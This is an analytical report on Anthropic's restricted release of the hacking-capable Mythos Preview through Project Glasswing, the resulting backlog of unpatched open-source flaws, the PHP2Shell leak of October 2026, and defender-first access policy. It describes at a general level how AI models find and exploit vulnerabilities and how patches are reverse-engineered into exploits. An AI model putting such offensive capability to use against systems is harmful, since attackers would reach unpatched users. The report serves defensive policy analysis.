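Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before the announcement.

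Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos Preview's capabilities before long, and some of them might not restrict their models. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It wanted defenders to use the time until then.

### Who got access

The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network suppliers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose them because many people depend on their code. When Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone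 who installs the update benefits.

The partners were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

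On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, many of them in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### From suspected flaw to patch

The partners worked on their own products while Anthropic scanned open-source software, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), covered both efforts.

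After a month, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

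There is no public count of how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired. The record for open-source software is much better, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to each suspected flaw. Anthropic (2026) gave the first figures in May, and the latest are from November:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
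| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| – of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The reports had gone to 281 projects by May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and to 680 by November. The May and November figures are not perfectly comparable, because the May figures cover only Mythos Preview and the November figures also cover other Claude models.

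In May Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the suspected flaws it had found as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these, found that 1,587 were real, and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 such flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 to maintainers, who had patched 75.

### Where the work piled up

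Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but since Mythos Preview it has depended on how quickly they can check, report and patch them. An outside firm has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else.

The table shows how far these steps fell behind. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of suspected flaws grew by about 91 a day, while outside firms reviewed about 27 a day and maintainers patched about three. At those rates, even if Claude found no more flaws, reviewers would need around three years to work through the suspected flaws that nobody has yet reviewed or reported, and maintainers would need nearly four years to patch those already reported.

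Anthropic has sent more reports without outside review, often because maintainers asked for them, but this means maintainers must do the checking themselves. They had acknowledged 91% of reports by May but only 71% by November. Some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That seems hard to reconcile with 75 patches for 530 reports. The discrepancy is probably because the average covers only flaws already patched, which in the first weeks of a programme are bound to be the ones that were quickest to fix.

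Companies patched flaws in their own code much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product for scanning and repairing a company's own software, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been less severe, but the difference in speed is still large. Anthropic attributes it mostly to who does the repairs, since a company can change its own code at once, while an outside finder has to go through a volunteer maintainer.

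In October Anthropic tried to ease the problem with a free, opt-in scanning service for open-source projects. It again named human checking as the bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), the company had also set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers repair flaws. The credits pay for more AI work, which helps if the model writes good patches, but they don't pay volunteers to review those patches.

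### How long the window lasted

| Date in 2026 | Days since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing |
| 30 April | 23 | AISI publishes a test in which a rival closed model slightly outscores Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected partners and, in the same week, Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | 66 | A US government order leads Anthropic to suspend both |
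| 16 June | 70 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 1 July | 85 | Fable 5 returns |
| August | 116–146 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 |
| 6 October | 182 | Anthropic merges Glasswing into a broader access programme |

The window ended at different times for different people, depending on when they got a substitute. Customers of other closed models had something close to Mythos Preview within weeks. By 23 June, OpenAI's specialist security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, outperformed even Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

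From June, the public could buy Fable 5, a model of the same class. The Atlantic Council called it a "safeguarded" version of Mythos. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general access.

For attackers who wanted a model without any controls, the important date is the release of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview. Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* described GLM-5.2 as one in June, but CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is a better candidate, since Anthropic's researchers treat it as comparable, at least for building exploits. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months; one company published the weights of such a model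 within three months.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that maintainers had patched 421 of the open-source flaws by early September. They had therefore patched at most 421 when GLM-5.3 came out. Even if all of these were serious, they would be only about 11% of the 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected from its May results alone. Anthropic also warns that a published patch may not yet be widely installed.

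At the other extreme, Mozilla had fixed its 271 Firefox flaws by 22 May, about ten weeks before GLM-5.3 could have appeared. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' lead may have been enough for defenders such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks. This is plausible for companies that employ their own engineers and control how updates reach users. But the window was much too short for open-source projects that depend on volunteers, and many companies build their products on those projects' code.

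Attackers using GLM-5.3 would still have to find the unpatched flaws themselves, because Anthropic keeps the details private. But a similar model pointed at the same code could find many of them again.

### Was Mythos Preview really better?

Some security specialists doubted that the window protected anyone, because they thought attackers could already do the same things with older models. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, took this view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling the belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws "just not true".

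Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from building a working exploit for it, two skills that the argument often conflates. On building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it.

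Many people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal because some of the early tests used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's partners had a stronger version. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large software organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI was funding similar work. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

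AISLE, a security company, reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. This weakens the case that Mythos Preview was a leap in capability, though recognising a flaw someone has already found may be easier than finding it in a large program. Curl, a data transfer tool, is a harder test because AI scanners had already searched its code thoroughly. Only one of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

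The Firefox results suggest the opposite. Mozilla's later search found ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found two Firefox versions earlier, though the comparison doesn't show how much effort Mozilla put into each search.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, also stressed fewer false alarms, along with speed. Fewer false alarms matter a lot to defenders because human checking is the slowest part of their work.

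Withholding Mythos Preview during the early-access window therefore mainly kept attackers from building exploits more easily. It did less to stop them from finding flaws, which they could already do with public models. Defenders outside Glasswing could also have started looking for flaws in their own code in April without waiting for an invitation, as Claude Security's customers did.

### Disputes over the figures

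Schneier also complained that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed. He found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches. It was early in the 90 days that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason now looks weaker. The 90 days for every flaw reported by 22 May ended on or before 20 August, and even if all the patches counted by early September were for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers had patched only 26% of them.

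Anthropic has a better answer on secrecy. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so for each finding it plans to report, the company first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. Once it releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had recorded those same details by the date it published the hash. Until then, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and the firms it pays to judge how important the flaw is.

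In November the security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against Anthropic's. VulnCheck had counted only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, whereas Anthropic's total of patched flaws was 629, which was 208 more than in early September. Cornelißen also pointed out that the list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

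VulnCheck also misread the roughly 1,650 entries marked as duplicates, taking them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Claude itself had found more than once. Garrity's September analysis provides better evidence for VulnCheck's concern, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

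Other criticisms are harder to answer. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings turned out to be real, but that figure covers only the 17% that outside firms have reviewed. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. This matters when maintainers have little time for repairs, because they can't tell which reports to read first.

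Curl's developers had further trouble in the autumn. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, they rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen's much smaller scanning project, which checks every finding before reporting it, has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that sending fewer and better reports can get a larger share of flaws fixed.

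VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. The figure could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers got to them, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

### The defenders who were left out

The first partners were mostly large American companies. Anthropic justifies this choice by arguing that repairs to widely used software spread to everyone else. That works for flaws in the software itself, but it doesn't help a hospital with a badly configured network, or one that can't install updates without interrupting care.

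The June expansion brought in more countries and industries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the new members. Ten days later, the US order against foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 altogether, so foreign defenders' access depended on American policy as well as Anthropic's. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that the government had also reportedly held up a wider rollout of Mythos, partly because computing power was short.

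Even the expanded programme had only about 200 members, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. An open-source security researcher told Axios that restricting American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what was coming as Chinese models improved.

### OpenAI's broader programme

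OpenAI instead lets defenders who qualify apply for different levels of access to specialised models, beginning with GPT-5.4-Cyber, through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) contrasts Glasswing's small restricted group with OpenAI's wider distribution and graduated safeguards. OpenAI calls its approach "controlled acceleration" and has proposed extending it to democratic allies over time.

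A broad programme can reach defenders Anthropic would never have invited, such as a regional hospital or a lone software maintainer. It also requires checking many more people, any of whom could be lying or have their account stolen. Whether it is riskier to admit too many people or too few depends largely on the model's lead. While attackers have no equivalent model, a single dishonest member can do a lot of harm. Once they have one, that member gains little from access, and excluding defenders delays them needlessly.

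Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's position as its lead has shrunk. In October it merged Glasswing with its own programme for verified security professionals, which now has three levels of access. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd (2026) reported that experts expected repairs to remain the bottleneck despite the wider access. OpenAI's programme has no comparable count of flaws found and patched, so it is not yet possible to tell which approach protected more people.

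### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon think that both companies focus too much on who may use a model. In 2025 they coined the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain as much as possible relative to attackers. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls Glasswing a differential access programme, but Ee and Kraprayoon see keeping a model from attackers as only half of the strategy, and actively helping defenders use it as the other half.

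They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which delays infections without curing anyone. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the Western ones and many elderly people did not take them. Many people died after the restrictions ended. Similarly, an AI company could withhold a model for a year without hospitals becoming any safer in that time.

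They propose a government-backed programme to make use of the time:

- Triage means deciding whom to help first. A government could start with cloud and security companies, which reach many customers at once, or with power, water and transport operators, where an attack would do the most damage.
- Translation means turning a general model into a tool that a water company can actually run. National laboratories could test such tools on digital copies of control systems, so that a mistake wouldn't shut down a real plant.
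- Distribution means getting the tools into use. Engineers would work inside organisations that can't afford to hire them, as the software company Palantir's engineers do with its defence customers.

UPGRADE, a programme run by the American health research agency ARPA-H, already does some of this for hospitals. It is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment and software. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the market won't do this without help, because small hospitals and utilities have little money and their systems vary widely.

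Glasswing's results support their main claim. Access to the model was enough for Mozilla, which had the staff to act on the findings. Anthropic also supplied thousands of findings for open-source software, but a shortage of people to check and fix them held up almost all of them, and more access would have added to the backlog.

But the proposal mainly addresses a different problem, which is that hospitals and utilities can't use the tools. Even with better tools, a hospital can't install a patch that no maintainer has written. A programme like this would therefore have to pay for maintainers' work as well as for engineers at hospitals and utilities. It would also have to be in place before the dangerous model exists. Ee and Kraprayoon say that training enough security staff could take years, and Glasswing's partners had about four months before GLM-5.3.

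### If the lead were shorter

Glasswing's record gives a rough estimate of how much open-source patching could be done in leads of different lengths. In a year at the 2026 pace, maintainers would patch about 1,100 of the flaws Anthropic reports. They would patch about 640 in seven months, 370 in four months and fewer than 100 in one month. These figures assume that nobody works faster under pressure. At that pace, even a year's lead would leave most of the 5,087 reported flaws unpatched. A company that owns its code could probably still do useful work with a one-month lead.

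Without a frontier lead, a defender-first window gives defenders no advantage, and they must rely on measures that work against an attacker with the same model. One is scanning new code before release, as many Glasswing partners now do. The maker of a private program can do this before any attacker has a copy, but it is harder for open-source projects, which often develop their code in public.

Defenders can also reduce the amount of software an attacker can reach, for example by turning off features that few people use. This can protect against flaws nobody has found. Constantin (2026) reported an effort of this kind across 25 open-source projects in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works".

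Network operators can also require a second proof of identity at login, limit what each account may do and keep detailed logs. AISI recommended such basics after finding that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly protected systems. AISI's tests did not include active defenders, so they don't show how well the model would do against a network that follows the advice.

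## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and patching without a lead

Defenders can also get ahead of attackers by learning about a flaw first, regardless of who has the better AI model. They usually do this through coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and keeps the details secret until a fix is out or a deadline passes. The usual deadline is 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

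In October 2026 a leak strained this arrangement by revealing that PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had two critical flaws. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws, together called PHP2Shell, before the fix was public. The mass break-ins that many specialists expected did not happen.

### What a disclosure deadline depends on

Landolt and colleagues describe an economic model of disclosure in which a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to write the patch but not enough to put it off. The deadline works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw and the maker patches it before anyone else finds it. Users also need time to install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it.

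AI weakens the first two conditions by making searches cheap enough for many people to run. Suppose *n* attackers are searching independently, and each finds a given flaw at an average rate of ρ per year. The chance that at least one finds it during a secret period of *T* years is

1 − e^(−nρT)

If one attacker is searching for a flaw and would need a year on average to find it, the chance of finding it within 90 days is 22%. With ten such attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is 92%. Shortening the period to 30 days lowers that chance to 56%, but only helps if the maker can finish the repair in that time.

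AI also makes it faster to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Comparing the old and new versions of a program shows which parts changed, and this often reveals the flaw. Landolt and colleagues say that turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks and now takes hours.

Something similar happened to WordPress, a widely used program for building websites, in July 2026. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), its developers released fixes on 17 July for two flaws that together let an attacker run code on a site. The security vendor Penligent notes that a working exploit was public by the next day. Tenable's *wp2shell (CVE-2026-63030, CVE-2026-60137)* reports that attacks on real sites followed within days of the disclosure.

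Installing patches is often much slower. If users install a patch at an even rate over *D* days, and a working exploit appears *E* days after the patch, the average system is exposed to that exploit for (D − E)²/2D days, or not at all if everyone finishes first. The figures below are illustrative, except that 63 days is the installation period in Landolt and colleagues' game:

| Time for all users to install the patch | Average exposure if the exploit takes 14 days | Average exposure if the exploit takes 1 day |
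|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 19 days | 31 days |
| 14 days | None | 6 days |
| 7 days | None | 2.6 days |
| 2 days | None | 0.25 days |

Faster exploits add about 11 days of exposure when installation takes nine weeks. Cutting installation to one week removes about 28 days of exposure, even with the faster exploits. Defenders can do this without having a better model than the attackers.

### Two years from the first signs to a fix

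Both PHP flaws involve the way PHP handles memory and errors, which affects nearly every request to a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP can leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. It also describes the other flaw, in which a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

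Either flaw could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The memory-limit flaw worked with default settings on one common setup, the Apache web server with its PHP module. The flaws affected every version back to PHP 5.4, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

One of PHP's developers saw the first signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024, while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and every possible fix would have broken existing programs, given attackers new ways to crash servers, or required changes to many extensions that PHP's developers don't control. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the developers, calls the delay a "structural failure".

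Earlier in 2026 the foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos, but it credits later reports with showing how serious the flaw was. On 30 July the security company Calif began an audit of PHP through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a way to exploit the flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another way to exploit the flaw less than two weeks later.

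These reports show how quickly several teams can find the same flaw once they look at the same code, but not how many attackers were looking. The developers stopped arguing about whether to act because they now had a working attack. The fix became the foundation's top security priority, and people worked through weekends to finish it. It still took 71 days from the first report to the release, within the usual 90 days.

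### The leak

The foundation had planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, but the secret got out first.

| Time in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records the first known attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers begin circulating online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoy servers receive a request that looks like an attack |
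| 21 October, early | The software company Chainguard publishes packages containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq's decoys receive the first of a second kind of attack request |

Mistakes by people on the defending side caused much of the trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes someone who posted without knowing the information was secret. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and the foundation thinks they helped others develop exploits faster.

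Chainguard broke the agreement deliberately. It had received the patch early so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. Shipping the patch before then protected those customers but also let attackers study it while everyone else was waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports didn't hold up.

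Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, which suggests Lorenc was right that someone already knew about the flaws. This is a reason to release the fix to everyone sooner. PHP's developers had reserved the right to do so if they saw evidence of attacks, but Greig reports that the foundation could not have released the fix immediately because it was still being packaged.

Some organisations protected themselves by closing their sites, and Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access, according to Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

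### What attackers managed to do

Attackers started quickly but had trouble breaking in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, decoy servers and other sensors run by a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Most of the addresses had sent only probes, but 171 had begun sending code to run on the target.

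A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had set up to be easy to exploit. The attacks proved that outsiders had working exploits within five days of the patch, but not that they could reliably break into ordinary servers. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said that the whole industry had been spending its AI budgets on the problem and that reliable, indiscriminate attacks still weren't happening.

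Skilled people could do better. The security company Trail of Bits had a private exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard configurations of both main kinds of PHP server and gave the attacker full control of the machine. AI is said to have cut the time from patch to exploit to hours. If the chief executive was right, this flaw took only a few days longer.

On 26 October there were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation, and Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and entering a network linked to the US government. These break-ins are serious, but 24 devices is very few compared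 with the millions of servers that run PHP.

The other published reports don't support a claim as strong as the headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) that the exploit was ravaging servers.

The October fix was also incomplete. In November PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that one of them was a gap in the October fix. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a new way for attackers to run code if they could interrupt PHP while it was replacing a visitor's saved session. A site that updated on 21 October and did not update again was therefore still at risk.

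### Why the damage was limited

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits coordinated disclosure and luck. The flaws stayed secret for most of the ten weeks, long enough for PHP's developers to arrange for the biggest web hosts to get patches before the public release. One large host can protect many websites at once. The luck was that the flaws were hard to exploit. If they had been as easy to exploit as the WordPress flaw, the leak on 20 October could have led to mass break-ins before most sites had a patch.

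Researchers still don't know how the attackers behind the 17 October attempt learned of the flaws. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. Theft would be a reason to tell fewer people in advance, while independent discovery would be a reason to release fixes sooner. The public evidence also doesn't show whether the attackers used open-weight models, though they could have, since GLM-5.3 had been available since August.

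The number of systems still at risk is also uncertain. An analysis cited by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, showed versions that PHP's developers no longer repair. Only 85,000 had the newest versions available just before the emergency. The analysis counted visible servers, and some may have had protection that it didn't detect. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch.

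Systems that never get a patch can cancel out the benefit of quick updates elsewhere. Suppose half of all systems update within a week, the other half never do, and an exploit appears after one day. Over the first 63 days, the average system is exposed for 32 days, slightly longer than if every system got the patch and the slowest took nine weeks.

### Lambert's reassessment

PHP2Shell was one of several incidents that led people to call the month "Black October". Many other critical flaws came to light, including some in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their code. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump in danger. He also said that people who warned about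 open weights had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

On 30 October he largely stood by this, but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He regretted not saying what "fine" meant. By then he expected the software industry to go through an expensive and difficult change in how it works, with people managing to fix the most urgent problems as they arose. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still objected to predictions of outright disaster.

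Lambert doubts there will be a disaster, mainly because victims are hard to reach. He cites Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Victims are much easier to reach through a flaw in a web server, because anyone on the internet can send the server a request.

The events of October 2026 don't settle the argument. The lack of mass break-ins fits Lambert's view, but PHP's developers had ten weeks to prepare and the flaws were hard to exploit. The rush of disclosures isn't good evidence against open weights, because the known discoveries in the PHP case came from security companies and from OpenAI, which develops closed models. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, but warns that the industry was suffering major thefts long before.

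### The same tools for every defender

The PHP developers' experience gives some support to Lambert's argument that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that they got access to Claude Mythos mostly through connections made at Alpha-Omega, an organisation that supports open-source security. They also had Daybreak Red, an OpenAI system restricted to approved defenders. Daubois credits the PHP Foundation with making such access possible. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no foundation or connections, but can get an open-weight model on the day it comes out.

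Better tools would not have been enough for PHP, though. Its developers had known about the memory-limit flaw for about two years and had used one of the best models before Calif's report. They lacked people and a way to reach a decision. Between 1 July and 14 October they closed 106 reports, about one a day, that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and published 15 real vulnerabilities. AI helps them group reports with the same cause, but a person checks every report and writes or reviews every patch. If every defender gets a good model, maintainers will receive even more reports, as Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws also suggests.

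Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. For volunteer projects, paying maintainers may therefore help more than a better model would.

### Defences that work without a better model

Automatic updates shorten the slowest part of the process. WordPress sites can install security releases without the owner doing anything. PHP usually arrives through a hosting company or the maker of the operating system, which has to prepare its own package first. Some hosts do most of this work for their customers. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reported that the hosting services run by the makers of Laravel, a popular PHP toolkit, were working directly with the PHP Foundation to add the patched versions. In the earlier calculation, cutting installation from 63 days to two reduced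 average exposure to a one-day exploit from 31 days to six hours. The main risk is that a bad update can break many sites at once.

Releasing updates quickly therefore requires testing them quickly. PHP's developers reproduce reported faults on Linux, macOS and Windows, using builds that detect memory errors as the program runs. Much of this testing can run automatically. But tests can miss problems, as the incomplete October fix shows, and they are least likely to cover the third-party extensions that made the repair difficult.

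A firewall can block attacks while a site waits for the patch. Wordfence released protection against the WordPress flaws on the same day as the official fix. A firewall's maker can respond quickly because it can write one rule for all its customers, and that rule can also protect old software that will never get a patch. However, attackers may find a form of the attack that the rule doesn't block.

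Operators can also turn off features that attackers might use. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) lists two stopgaps that people recommended before the fix came out. One switched off PHP's tracking of upload progress, and the other blocked the type of request that browsers use to upload files. Each takes a few lines of configuration, though the second stops visitors from uploading anything. Neither was a reliable substitute for the patch, and a PHP developer who knew the details warned at the time that only upgrading would work.

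Safer programming languages prevent some flaws. PHP's engine is written mostly in C, which leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. Languages such as Rust check a program's memory use before it runs, and would rule out most errors like the two in PHP2Shell. Rewriting the engine in such a language would be a large project and could break the same extensions that held up the smaller repair. It also wouldn't stop attacks that don't rely on memory errors. WordPress's own code is written in PHP, which manages memory for the programmer, yet one of the July flaws let attackers insert commands into database queries.

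Shared clearing houses, such as the US government's Gold Eagle, could reduce the work of handling reports. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same fault to PHP's developers, and a central body could combine such reports before they reached a maintainer. It could also speed up paperwork such as the security notices that other projects depend on, some of which Daubois says GitHub now takes weeks to review. But a clearing house would hold a collection of unpatched flaws that would be very valuable to a thief, and the PHP leak shows how hard it is for many organisations to keep a secret. It also can't write the patch for a project that has nobody to do it.

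Isolation is often the best option for equipment that can't be updated. Industrial controllers in factories and water plants may run for decades. Their operators may be unable to stop them for an update, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. Putting a controller on a separate network that accepts connections only from a few approved computers makes its flaws much harder to reach, whichever AI model the attacker has. Isolation also makes remote maintenance slower and more expensive, and it depends on the devices that separate the networks. The hackers in Corvin's report had compromised 24 firewalls. A public website can't be isolated this way because it has to accept requests from strangers, but its owner can limit the harm from a break-in by separating the server from payroll or patient records.

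## Biological misuse, where defences take years

After Mythos Preview, Mozilla could protect Firefox's users by fixing the browser's code, and a lead of a few weeks may have been enough. Governments can't protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles of equipment all take a long time to put in place, and that perfect protection against pathogens is nearly impossible. A software company can copy one fix to every user, but someone has to make, pay for and deliver each mask, air filter and dose of vaccine.

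Open-weight models have recently been three to ten months behind closed ones on most measures. If the lag in biology is similar, work on most biological defences has to start before a dangerous model exists. Nobody has measured the lag in biology, however, and the danger is less certain than in hacking, because a model can break into a computer unaided but a person still has to do the laboratory work.

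### Stronger safeguards from 2025

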